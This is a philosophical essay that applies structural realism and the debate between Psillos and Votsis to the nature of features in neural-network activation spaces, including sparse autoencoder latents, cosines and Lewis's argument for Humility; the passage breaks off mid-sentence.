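# Structure and intrinsic nature in activation-space features of neural networks

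## Structural realism and the features of neural networks

Structural realism is the position in the philosophy of science that a successful theory can reveal how unobservable things, such as electrons and fields, relate to one another. According to its best-known version, no theory can reveal what those things are like in themselves. The philosopher John Worrall revived the position in 1989, and most of the argument since then has drawn on examples from physics.

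Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image classifiers, are a newer kind of example. A network learns its behaviour from data, so its designers do not know in advance how it works inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these inner workings and explain them in terms of features, such as a network's representation of the colour red or of the Golden Gate Bridge. They usually locate features by directions and angles in a space of numbers, and they record which inputs activate each feature and how it affects the output. Nearly all of this information is about relations. Whether a feature also has a nature of its own is a version of the structural realist's problem.

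### Two arguments about scientific realism

Scientific realists believe that the unobservable entities in our best theories exist and are roughly as the theories describe them. Their main support is the no-miracles argument, whose best-known version Hilary Putnam gave in 1975. Physicists make very accurate predictions by assuming that electrons exist. If electrons didn't exist, or were nothing like what physicists suppose, that accuracy would be an astonishing coincidence. The argument is strongest when a theory predicts something new that it wasn't built to fit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) reports, Colin Howson, P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender object that the inference from success to truth depends on the share of all candidate theories that are true, a base rate we have no way to find out.

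The opposing argument comes from history. Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many theories predicted well and later turned out to be about things that do not exist, such as caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, and the ether, a supposed medium for light. According to this argument, called the pessimistic meta-induction, present theories do not differ in kind from those, so we should expect them to turn out the same way. Some realists answer that only mature theories with novel predictions should count, but the ether and caloric theories pass that test. Others say that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because the field causes the phenomena that people introduced the word to explain. Laudan replied that on those terms almost any theoretical word refers to something.

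Worrall thought that both arguments had force and wanted a position that respected both. His main example is the theory of light. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic solid ether that fills space, and he arrived at equations for how much light a surface reflects. Take light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays. The size of the reflected vibration, as a fraction of the incoming one and leaving its sign aside, is

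sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i is the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. For a ray that strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees the fraction is about 0.30, which means that the glass reflects about 9 per cent of the energy.

James Clerk Maxwell later described light as an oscillation of the electromagnetic field, and physicists after him gave up the ether. The equation still follows from Maxwell's theory, with the same angles and the same 9 per cent, but the number is now a comparison of electric field strengths rather than movements of the ether. Worrall concluded that the continuity between the theories "is one of form or structure, not of content". If we believe only what Fresnel's theory implied about structure, its success is no miracle, because that part was right. Losing the ether doesn't undermine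 this belief, because we never committed ourselves to the ether.

This case is unusual because old equations more often survive only as approximations that hold within some limit. The surviving structure also doesn't have to be mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies released. They classed combustion, respiration and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification even though it rejected phlogiston.

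### Epistemic and ontic versions

Worrall's paper leaves open whether the nature of things exists but is unknown to us, or does not exist. James Ladyman distinguished these two readings in 1998.

Epistemic structural realism is the view that we can know the structure of the unobservable world but not the nature of what has that structure. A thing's intrinsic nature is what it is like in itself, apart from its relations to other things. Henri Poincaré, whom Worrall cites as a forerunner, wrote of "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes" and held that science could still find the true relations between them. Defenders disagree about how much we can know. On a moderate version, we can know which relations hold between things but not the things' intrinsic properties. Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap went further and held that we can know only the pattern that the relations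 form. For example, if we know that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, we know a concrete structure, which consists of particular things in particular, identified relations. If we know only that some relation links a first thing to a second and the second to a third, we know an abstract structure, which a chain of command also has. Stathis Psillos, the best-known critic of epistemic structural realism, denies that anyone can separate structure from nature.

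Ontic structural realism is the view that structure is fundamental and that objects have no nature beyond it. Ladyman and Steven French developed it largely from quantum physics, in which two entangled electrons can have no property that distinguishes one from the other. French holds, more radically, that there are no individual objects. Michael Esfeld keeps objects but holds that all their properties are relations to other objects. Many philosophers object that relations need things to relate, which is a far bigger problem for French's version than for Esfeld's.

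### Directions, norms and cosines

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. The state of the network at each layer is a list of numbers called an activation vector. We can treat a list of n numbers as a point in a space of n dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A layer's activation space is the space of all its possible activation vectors. The main activation space of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 dimensions.

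Two dimensions are enough to show the geometry. Take the activation vector (3, 4). Its norm, or length, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If we divide the vector by its norm we get (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and so keeps only the direction. To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the norm of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For example, it is 0.6 between (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and 0 between (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

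Interpretability researchers apply this geometry in the linear representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the length of an activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. Some features do not fit a single direction. The days of the week, for instance, form a loop in GPT-2's activations.

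The angles between directions also affect how well a network works. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network learned to spread the five directions like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.31. If one feature is present at strength 1, a projection onto its neighbour's direction therefore gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions superposition, and they call the false reading interference. The network can still work with some interference because features that are rarely present seldom occur together.

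In the residual stream of a language model, the running total to which each layer adds its output, no operation singles out particular axes. We could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and have a network that does the same computation. Every coordinate would change, but every norm and cosine would stay the same, so how a direction lies relative to others in the residual stream doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Where a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, the axes do affect the computation, and Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis.

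### Sparse autoencoders and latents

Researchers do not know beforehand which directions a network uses. A common way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. In the notation of Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation for an input x is

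â(x) = h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ + b

Each dⱼ is a direction, each hⱼ(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of direction j on input x, and b is a constant offset. Training pushes â(x) towards the real activation and pushes most of the strengths to zero. Suppose b is zero and an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths on some input are 2 and 5, the reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4).

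Doubling the length of dⱼ and halving hⱼ(x) would leave the sum unchanged, so designers usually fix the norm of every dⱼ at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could reduce a penalty on large strengths by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making the reconstruction any sparser. The norm of a learned direction is therefore a convention. The length of the contribution hⱼ(x)dⱼ is informative, and it varies from input to input.

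Suvorikova and colleagues call the pair (hⱼ, dⱼ) a latent, and the set of latents that one SAE learns is its dictionary. They prove that neither half of the pair determines the other, since two latents can share a direction but never be active on the same input, and two latents with identical patterns of activity can have perpendicular directions.

A latent belongs to the SAE, an instrument that researchers train after the network is finished, whereas a feature is a property of the network's own representations or behaviour. A latent may or may not capture a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an imagined network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each coloured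 shape, because it can then represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. The larger SAE has a "blue square" latent even though the network represents only blue and square. Real SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same network, do learn different latents.

### What researchers mean by "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and found fault with each. The first, any function of the input, would count an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as a feature. The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude anything a network has discovered and we have not. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of the network), but admitted that it was slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*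 (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits (the subnetworks that produce a given behaviour) among the things called features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Some of the confusion has a simpler source in the word "feature" itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use the word sometimes for a part of the network, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content, or what it is about. The distinction matters here because a direction in activation space that represents the Golden Gate Bridge has different relations from the bridge itself and, if the two have intrinsic natures at all, a different intrinsic nature.

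Barez and colleagues define a feature associated with a concept as a "geometric structure in the model's activation space" whose activation predicts the presence of the concept and causally affects its expression. The geometry belongs to the vehicle, and the concept is the content. More than one structure may meet this definition for the same concept. Researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified.

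### Applying the dispute to features

Little published work connects structural realism with features. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, comes closest. Culcu lists the question of whether to interpret learned features "intrinsically or relationally" as a parallel between the two fields, but does not answer it. The paper sorts five publications by the philosophical position they imply and classifies none as structural realist. This result carries little weight because the sample is small and only one person classified it. Culcu also defines structural realism as the belief that structures exist in nature and await discovery, which omits the limit on knowledge that concerned Worrall. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the no-miracles argument for scientific realism to support the claim that features in good explanations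 of networks are real, though a feature could be real and still consist only of relations.

The argument from abandoned theories has a counterpart too, although the history is short. Researchers first hoped that single neurons would be the basic units of explanation, but turned to directions after finding that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. As in Fresnel's case, something survived the change, since a neuron is itself a direction along a coordinate axis. This case differs from the physics one because anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and activation, while the ether was beyond inspection, so a lack of instruments will not explain why some part of a feature's nature escapes us, if any does.

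A feature's relational profile is everything a researcher can establish about it. At its widest, the profile includes the feature's relations to other features, to the inputs that activate it and to the outputs that change when someone strengthens or removes it. An epistemic structural realist about features would expect the complete profile to leave the feature's intrinsic nature unknown. An ontic structural realist would say that the profile is all there is to the feature. They disagree about whether there is anything about a feature specified by directions, norms and relations that a full account of its relations would leave out.

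## The argument that structure and nature cannot be separated

Stathis Psillos denies that a full account of a thing can leave out its nature. In his view, once a physicist has given the electron's mass, charge and spin, its relations to other particles and the laws it obeys, the physicist has said what an electron is, and nothing remains for the epistemic structural realist to call unknowable. Psillos raised this objection to Worrall in a 1995 paper and expanded it in the 1999 book *Scientific Realism*. In *Is Structural Realism Possible?* (2001), he questioned whether structural realism is viable. Neither these works nor the replies to them concern neural networks.

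### Psillos's argument

Psillos does not number the steps, but they come to this:

1. To say what an entity is is to give its properties, its relations to other things and the laws it obeys.
2. A complete list of these leaves nothing out, so there is no further "nature" behind them.
3. Science can discover the properties on the list as well as the relations and laws.
4. Therefore the advice to believe only what a theory implies about structure rules out nothing that ordinary scientific realists believe.

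If the argument works, epistemic structural realism is the same position as scientific realism. Votsis (2012), in *How Not to Be a Realist*, defends epistemic structural realism against this charge and quotes the central passage from Psillos's book, where Psillos wrote that "to say what an entity is is to show how this entity is structured" and that talk of something left over after a complete description is obscure.

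Psillos supports the first premise by pointing to the way scientists talk. When they discuss the nature of an entity, he observes, they ascribe a group of basic properties and relations to it and write equations for its behaviour. His example is mass. Physicists have found that mass resists acceleration, is a source of gravity and is equivalent to energy. They learned more about what mass is with each discovery, and they did not study its nature separately from its structure. Psillos adds that a nature over and above all this belongs with the "forms" and "substances" of medieval philosophy, which the seventeenth-century scientific revolution overthrew.

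David Papineau reached the same conclusion in 1996 with a shorter argument that didn't object to the word "nature". He argued that we never have direct insight into unobservable things and always approach them through a structure of theoretical assumptions, so Worrall's "restriction of belief to structural claims is in fact no restriction at all". Papineau's argument could be right even if things have hidden natures, because it depends only on what ordinary realists ever claimed to know.

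Psillos also makes an argument about first-order properties, which belong to a thing itself, as charge belongs to an electron, while second-order properties belong to properties or relations, as transitivity belongs to "heavier than". Votsis (2005), in *The Upward Path to Structural Realism*, reports that Psillos finds three possible meanings in the claim that we can know only structure. It might mean that we can't know individual objects, or objects and their first-order properties, or objects, first-order properties and relations. Psillos thinks only the last would put a principled limit on knowledge, and he sees no reason to accept it. We pick out unobservable things by what they do, which depends on their first-order properties. An electron moves as it does in a magnetic field because of its charge and mass, so someone who knows its causal role seems to know about its charge and mass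 too.

### Two meanings of "structure"

Votsis's main reply is that Psillos uses "structure" to mean concrete structure, such as particular electrons repelling one another because of their charge, while structural realists in Russell's tradition mean abstract structure. Two concrete structures share an abstract structure if they are isomorphic, meaning we can pair their objects so that objects in one stand in a relation exactly when their partners in the other stand in the corresponding relation.

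If we know a thing only "up to isomorphism", we know very little about what it is like. For example, adapting a case from Votsis, we might know that three objects have a property P, that two have a property Q, and that every object with P bears a relation R to every object with Q. This is true of three teachers who teach the same two pupils, and also of three magnets that attract the same two nails. We know how many objects there are and how they are arranged, but not what P, Q and R are.

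With this meaning of "structure", the premise that science can discover a thing's properties begs the question, since the structural realist says that we know those properties only up to isomorphism. Votsis's doctoral thesis, *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories* (2004), correspondingly defines a thing's "nature" as whatever part of its properties a description up to isomorphism does not capture. Votsis concedes that Worrall never made the distinction clear and that the word "nature" has too many historical associations. But if we follow Psillos and let "nature" cover all of a thing's properties, the structural realist can say that we know only part of its nature. Redhead made the same point in *Quests of a Realist* (2001), a review of Psillos's book, and called the dispute over the word "nature" a "semantic red herring".

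Votsis illustrates the difference between form and subject matter with two laws of physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses, and Coulomb's gives the electrical force between two charges:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

Here r is the distance between the two bodies, and G and k are constants. In both cases, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, and doubling one of the masses or charges doubles the force. The equations have the same form, but physicists do not confuse mass with charge. Psillos could take this as proof that physicists know more than form. Votsis answers that the context in which we use an equation tells us which quantity it concerns. We can measure mass with a balance, for example, and charge with an electrometer, without knowing what mass or charge is like in itself.

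This answer concedes more than Votsis acknowledges. Knowing that charge deflects an electrometer means knowing a particular causal relation in which charge stands, which is a piece of concrete structure. The structural realist therefore claims to know an abstract pattern and some identified links between it and our instruments. This is still less than Psillos thinks we know, but more than the slogan "all we can know is structure" implies. The example is also imperfect, because masses always attract while like charges repel, so a slightly larger set of laws would distinguish the two quantities by form alone.

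Structural realists have good reason to want the links to instruments, because the mathematician M.H.A. Newman argued that we learn almost nothing from claims about abstract structure alone. Psillos also endorses that objection. Votsis points out that Psillos cannot hold both that structural realists claim too little to be realists and that they claim as much as everyone else, unless he means the two charges as a dilemma. A structural realist might answer Newman's objection by adding some nonstructural knowledge, but that might turn the position into ordinary realism.

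Votsis thinks structural realists can add some non-structural knowledge without becoming ordinary realists. Russell, for instance, assumed that our perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes. Psillos himself has listed some non-structural facts that we know about physical objects: they are not abstract, they exist in space and time, and they have causal powers. All physical objects share these features, so we can't use them to distinguish an electron from any other physical object. Ordinary realism would follow only from specific non-structural knowledge of particular kinds of thing.

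### Causes we know little about

Votsis responds to Psillos's argument from causal roles with an analogy. Suppose someone mugs you because he is necessarily evil. His evil nature is essential to the cause of the mugging, but you can know that somebody mugged you without knowing anything about his nature. Similarly, a property may be essential to what an electron does even if we don't know what the property is.

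The analogy shows that a property can have effects even if we don't know what it is. It doesn't show that we can never find out, since the police might catch the mugger and learn a good deal about him. Structural realists need a reason to think that some properties can't be discovered, and Votsis's 2005 paper draws one from Russell's theory of perception. If two objects look alike except that one is red and the other green, I can infer that they differ in some property, but not what the property is. If I put them under a microscope, I will see new relations among their parts, and can infer corresponding relations in the objects. But I still learn only how the parts are related, and further investigation would only reveal more structure.

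This reasoning depends on Russell's principles that different perceptions have different causes and that relations between perceptions mirror relations between their causes. Votsis admits that both are questionable. The reasoning also assumes that we start with perceptions and infer what lies outside them, which many realists reject. David Lewis later argued on different grounds that some properties must stay unknown to us. Without an argument of this kind, Psillos has the stronger position, because he asked only why we should think first-order properties unknowable.

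### Which position collapses

Votsis also directs the charge of collapse at ordinary realists. He challenges them to name a specific, non-structural part of an abandoned theory that was essential to its success, survived into later theories, and could not be replaced by something with identical structure. If they can't, he says, they should stop claiming non-structural knowledge, which would make their position a form of epistemic structural realism. He finds some irony in Psillos's own remark that saying what a thing is means showing how it is structured.

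Psillos does have candidates. He lists three assumptions that Fresnel used to derive his laws of reflection, and holds that all of them were fundamentally correct and not purely structural:

- The velocity of the ether's molecules is proportional to the amplitude of the light wave.
- Energy stays constant as light passes from one medium to another.
- The rays at the boundary have a certain geometry.

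Votsis replies that the assumption about velocity is a mathematical relation, and that what survived of it now concerns electromagnetic field strengths, not molecules. The energy principle in its nineteenth-century form is also a relation between measurable quantities, in which the sum of each mass multiplied by the square of its velocity stays the same. He says geometry is a tool for calculation and doesn't describe any part of the world.

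Votsis is right that these examples look structural, but his condition about replacement makes the challenge nearly impossible to meet. Almost anything a scientist can state precisely has a form, and we can always imagine something else with the same form. An ordinary realist may therefore fail the test only because every describable property counts as structure under it. As Votsis noted in the thesis, Psillos comes close to contradicting himself when he says both that something beyond structure survives changes of theory and that nobody can distinguish structure from what lies beyond it. He could avoid this by saying that he borrows Worrall's distinction only to show that it fails.

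The meaning of "structured" in Psillos's sentence therefore determines whether ordinary realism turns into structural realism or the reverse. Psillos plainly means a concrete structure that includes properties such as charge, and anyone who knows that structure knows what ordinary realists say we know. If he meant abstract structure, he would have conceded the case to Votsis.

### Properties that persist when nothing happens

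In *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, Anjan Chakravartty (2004) accepts half of Psillos's argument. He identifies structure with concrete structure, specifically relations between causal properties. A causal property gives a thing dispositions, or tendencies to behave in particular ways in particular circumstances. For example, a body with mass will accelerate if a force acts on it. Since causal properties determine which relations a thing can enter, knowing the relations tells us something about the properties. These properties are part of the thing's nature, so knowledge of structure always includes some knowledge of natures. Chakravartty therefore agrees with Psillos that epistemic structural realism is false.

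He does not conclude that structure and nature are the same. A thing keeps its properties even when it isn't doing everything they enable it to do. The gas is disposed to rise in pressure when heated, even while nobody is heating it. A structure consists of relations, so it exists only where those relations hold. Sugar in a dry bowl keeps its nature, which includes being soluble, but the relation of dissolving is absent from its structure because there is no water for it to dissolve in.

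Chakravartty's distinction defeats the claim that a thing's nature is identical to its structure, at least if "structure" covers only relations that hold at the time. It does much less to undermine the premise that a complete list leaves nothing out, because Psillos's list contains properties and laws as well as relations. Someone who records that sugar is soluble, and the law by which it dissolves, has already recorded the disposition that sugar has while dry, so Chakravartty has not found anything that a complete description would miss.

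To Papineau's objection that structural realism collapses into ordinary realism, Chakravartty replies that the better forms of ordinary realism have been moving towards structuralism for years. Richard Boyd wrote of theories that become more accurate about the "causal structure" of the world, and Psillos uses the same phrase. Chakravartty's version also restricts what realists should believe. He advises them to believe in "detection properties", which have a causal link to our instruments, and to suspend judgement about the "auxiliary properties" that theories add to them. We need only the intensities and directions of the light to make sense of the equations that Fresnel and Maxwell share, so for these equations the ether and the electromagnetic field are both auxiliary. Chakravartty admits that it may be hard to tell the two kinds of property apart except in hindsight, but where we can,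 the restriction does rule something out.

### The ontic structural realist's answer

Ontic structural realists accept Psillos's point that a complete account of a thing's structure leaves nothing out, but they conclude that things have no natures apart from structure, whereas he concludes that we can know the natures of things. When James Ladyman proposed the view in 1998, one of his reasons for abandoning the epistemic version was Psillos's objection that nobody can draw the line between structure and nature. Ontic structural realism still differs from ordinary realism, which holds that there are objects whose own properties explain how they relate to one another.

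Chakravartty objects that properties can persist while the relations they make possible do not hold, which seems to show that something is prior to the relations. Ontic structural realists can reply that structure includes more than the relations that actually hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French, Ladyman and others think of structure as modal, so it includes what could and must happen as well as what does. The law that sugar dissolves in water is then part of the world's structure even when no sugar is dissolving. Esfeld (2009) goes further and argues that the fundamental physical structures are themselves causal powers. If so, an unmanifested disposition is part of structure and is not evidence of an underlying nature.

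Psillos (2004), in *The Structure, the Whole Structure and Nothing but the Structure?*, denies that ontic structural realists can explain causation if structure is all there is. Esfeld's proposal meets this objection by giving structures causal powers of their own, but such structures look rather like the things with natures that the view was meant to replace. Bas van Fraassen argues that the radical version, which does away with objects, leaves no difference between abstract and concrete structure, or between pure mathematics and physics. For example, Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law have the same form, and if there were only that form, nothing would make one of them about gravity and the other about electricity. A moderate ontic structural realist, who keeps objects and particular relations between them, can say that the relations themselves are different.

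### The argument for features

Nothing in Psillos's reasoning is special to physics. For a feature of a neural network, it would run as follows:

1. To say what a feature is is to give its direction in activation space, the angles between this direction and others, the inputs that activate the feature and its effects on the network's output.
2. A complete list of these leaves nothing out.
3. Researchers can discover everything on the list.
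4. Therefore a researcher who claims to know only a feature's relational profile has not admitted to any ignorance about the feature.

The premise about discovery is much stronger here than in physics. Russell thought that we know only abstract structure because we must infer everything from our perceptions, but researchers can read a network's weights and activations directly. When they compute a cosine of 0.6 between two directions, they know which directions they compared and that the relation is a cosine. This is knowledge of concrete structure, which removes most of the motivation for Votsis's best reply to Psillos. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. No one will ever test a feature on all of them, but researchers can test any one of them, so this is a practical limit and not the kind of ignorance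 that Worrall had in mind.

If researchers keep only the angles between directions, they are left with abstract structure. Suppose three directions in one network have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0 and −0.8, and so do three directions in a second network. The first three might represent colours and the second three tools, yet the table of cosines would be identical. Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law share a mathematical form in the same way. The inputs that activate the directions distinguish the two sets, as the balance and the electrometer distinguish mass from charge.

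Papineau's premise is false of activation vectors, which a researcher can print out, but true of features, because nobody finds a feature without some theoretical assumptions, such as the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. In the network imagined by Leask and colleagues, for example, an assumption about sparsity produces a "blue square" latent that the network itself does not use. Researchers might therefore know every number in a network and still disagree about what its features are.

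That disagreement weakens the premise about what a feature is. Physicists agree that mass, charge and spin belong on the list of an electron's properties, but interpretability researchers have not agreed on what belongs on the list for a feature. A critic who doesn't believe in hidden natures can still object that a list covering only the direction and its place in the network omits what the feature is about.

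Psillos's argument leads to ordinary realism because his list includes properties that seem to belong to a thing by itself, such as mass and charge. Features have few obvious counterparts to these. The length of a latent's direction is a convention, and so are its coordinates in the residual stream. Where the axes do matter, a coordinate still describes a relation between the direction and a particular neuron. Once we remove what depends on our conventions, every item on the list is a relation. If the list is also complete, the argument shows that a feature has no intrinsic nature, rather than that we can know it, which is what an ontic structural realist would say. Votsis's claim that the collapse leads to structuralism is therefore more convincing for features than it was for light, although this structuralism is not his own.

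Psillos's argument from causal roles is also easier to defend for neural networks. In physics, we know charge only through what charged things do, but a researcher can strengthen a direction in a network, watch the output change, and read off the direction itself. The researcher can therefore identify what plays the causal role, although the network may also represent the same concept in other ways.

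### Features that are not active

Most features are inactive most of the time. A network's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is inactive while the network processes a question about income tax, so it seems like the sugar in the dry bowl. Whether Chakravartty's distinction applies to the feature depends on which relations we mean.

A simple SAE computes a latent's strength by projecting the activation vector onto a learned direction, subtracting a threshold and replacing any negative result with zero. The threshold removes the weak false readings that interference produces. If the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is 1, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the latent fires with strength 4. The activation (4, −3) has a projection of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Subtracting the threshold gives −1, so the latent's strength is 0.

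When the latent is inactive, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, but its geometrical relations still hold. The cosine between its direction and (1, 0) is 0.6 for every input, because training fixed both directions and running the network does not change them. This has no clear parallel in Chakravartty's account, where the structure is present only while the thing behaves in the relevant way. His distinction applies to a feature's relations with inputs and outputs, but not to the angles between features.

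Even for inputs and outputs, it is not obvious what has the disposition. The sugar is in the bowl before anyone adds water, but whether a feature is present before it becomes active depends on what a feature is. If a feature is an event in a network's activations, no such event occurs during the tax question, and the disposition to produce one belongs to the network as a whole. If a feature is a standing part of the network, such as the weights that write to a direction and read from it, it is present throughout and is disposed to become active. The second reading fits how researchers speak when they say that a network "has" a feature that is not currently firing. On this reading Chakravartty's point holds, because the feature exists even though most of the causal relations it could enter do not.

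However, we can inspect what persists in the inactive feature. We usually learn that a substance is soluble by dissolving some of it, but we can calculate from the direction and threshold of the latent above how strongly it would fire on an activation that has never occurred. Similarly, the weights of the earlier layers determine which inputs would activate a network's own features. Weights are themselves connections between units, so the basis of the disposition looks like more structure. An inactive feature is therefore more than its current causal relations, as Chakravartty would expect, but it may still be no more than a relational profile that includes what would happen on other inputs.

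The hardest case is a latent that never fires on any text researchers try. If some unusual input would activate it, it still has a disposition to fire, just as sugar that never meets water is still soluble. If no possible input would activate it, it has no such disposition, and all that remains of its profile is a direction at certain angles to other directions, which a random vector in activation space also has.

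## What the intrinsic nature of a feature could be

If a feature has a nature that its relational profile leaves out, we should be able to say what that nature might be. The way engineers build and describe networks suggests four candidates: the physical state of the hardware, the coordinates of the feature's direction, the direction itself, and the norm. The feature's content might seem a better candidate, but whether content is intrinsic depends on how a network comes to represent anything.

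### The duplication test

The philosopher David Lewis described an intrinsic property as one that a thing has because of the way it is in itself. Theodore Sider's *Intrinsic Properties* gives the example of having long hair, which is intrinsic, and having a long-haired brother, which is not. A perfect duplicate of someone with both properties would also have long hair, but might not have a brother.

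This works for hair, but it can't define "intrinsic", because a perfect duplicate is just a thing with all the same intrinsic properties. Rae Langton and Lewis avoided this circularity in *Defining 'intrinsic'* (1998). They started from Jaegwon Kim's suggestion that an intrinsic property is one that a thing could have even if nothing else existed. A cube alone in the universe would still be a cube. Lewis objected that a thing could also be alone if nothing else existed, and being alone is plainly not intrinsic. Langton and Lewis therefore required that a thing be able to have the property or lack it, both when it is alone and when other things exist. Being a cube meets this requirement, but being alone doesn't, because a thing can't be alone when other things exist.

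Some contrived properties also pass, such as being either a cube with company or a sphere without any. A thing can have or lack this property whether or not anything else exists, yet a cube that has it would lose it if everything else disappeared. Langton and Lewis exclude such either-or properties and call the rest basic intrinsic properties. Two things are duplicates if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties, and a property is intrinsic if it never differs between duplicates. Critics doubt that we can say objectively which properties are either-or properties. Langton and Lewis reply that we can't easily avoid such judgements. In any case, none of the four candidates is contrived in this way.

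An intrinsic property may have nothing to do with a feature's nature. A paperback copy of *Emma* has its mass intrinsically, but that mass is not part of the novel's nature, because a heavier hardback contains the same novel. To be part of a feature's intrinsic nature, a property would have to pass the duplication test and be present wherever the feature occurs.

### The state of the hardware

A computer stores each activation as a string of bits. In one common 16-bit format, it rounds 0.6 to about 0.6001 and stores that as 0011100011001101. In the main memory of a graphics processor, each bit is the presence or absence of electric charge in a tiny capacitor. An exact duplicate of the capacitor would hold the same charge even outside a computer, so the charge passes the duplication test. If we could also never find out what the charge is, it would resemble the hidden nature that epistemic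 structural realists expect.

Lewis's "Ramseyan Humility" (draft 2001, print 2009) argues that we are ignorant in this way. A memory cell shows how the argument starts. Suppose we know only that the cell has two states, X and Y, that writing a 1 puts it into X and writing a 0 puts it into Y, and that reading it gives 1 from X and 0 from Y. This describes the states' roles but not what they are. X is a full capacitor in some cells and an empty one in others, which engineers call anti-cells. The description is true of both kinds, and nobody can tell them apart from what the memory returns.

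A sentence that replaces the names of things with "there is something that" is a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis imagined one for the whole of physics. Whittle (2006), in *On an Argument for Humility*, sets out the reasoning, which in a simplified form is:

1. Suppose that we have the true and final theory of fundamental physics. It identifies each fundamental property, such as mass, by its role, which consists of the laws it obeys and the places where it occurs.
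2. The theory's Ramsey sentence says only that some properties play these roles, but it makes the same predictions about what we can observe.
3. Any property could have played any role. Mass and charge, for example, could have traded places, so that mass did everything that charge does now and the reverse.
4. If they had, the Ramsey sentence would still be true and every observation would be the same.
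5. Therefore no observation can tell us which property plays which role.

Lewis called the conclusion Humility. The third step assumes quidditism, the view that a property has an identity, or quiddity, that doesn't depend on what it does. Lewis also gave a version in which the replacements are properties that do nothing in our world or don't exist in it. Frank Jackson had offered another version in 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*. One property might play a role for a while before a second took over, and we would think there had been only one all along.

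Langton reached a similar conclusion, also in 1998, in an interpretation of Kant. On this reading, we can know about things only by being affected by them, and they affect us through their causal powers. A thing's powers depend on both the thing and the laws of nature, so a thing with the same intrinsic properties would have had different powers under different laws. Knowing its powers therefore doesn't give us knowledge of its intrinsic properties. James Van Cleve objects that if causal laws could have been different, nothing about an object guarantees any of its effects on us, so Langton's reasoning would leave us with no knowledge of objects at all.

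### Objections to Humility

Schaffer's *Quiddistic Knowledge* (2005) makes a similar complaint about Lewis. Lewis says that we can't know which property plays the mass role, because everything would look the same if another property played it. A sceptic argues in the same way that I can't know I have hands, because everything would look the same if I were a brain in a vat. Schaffer thinks that any good answer to the sceptic also answers Lewis. For instance, if we may reject the vat hypothesis because it explains our experience poorly, we may reject swapped properties for the same reason. Dustin Locke, who defends Lewis in *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility*, has a convincing reply to this example. We choose between two explanations by looking at how they differ, and we can object to the extra machinery in the vat hypothesis, but a world with mass and charge swapped is exactly as simple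 as ours.

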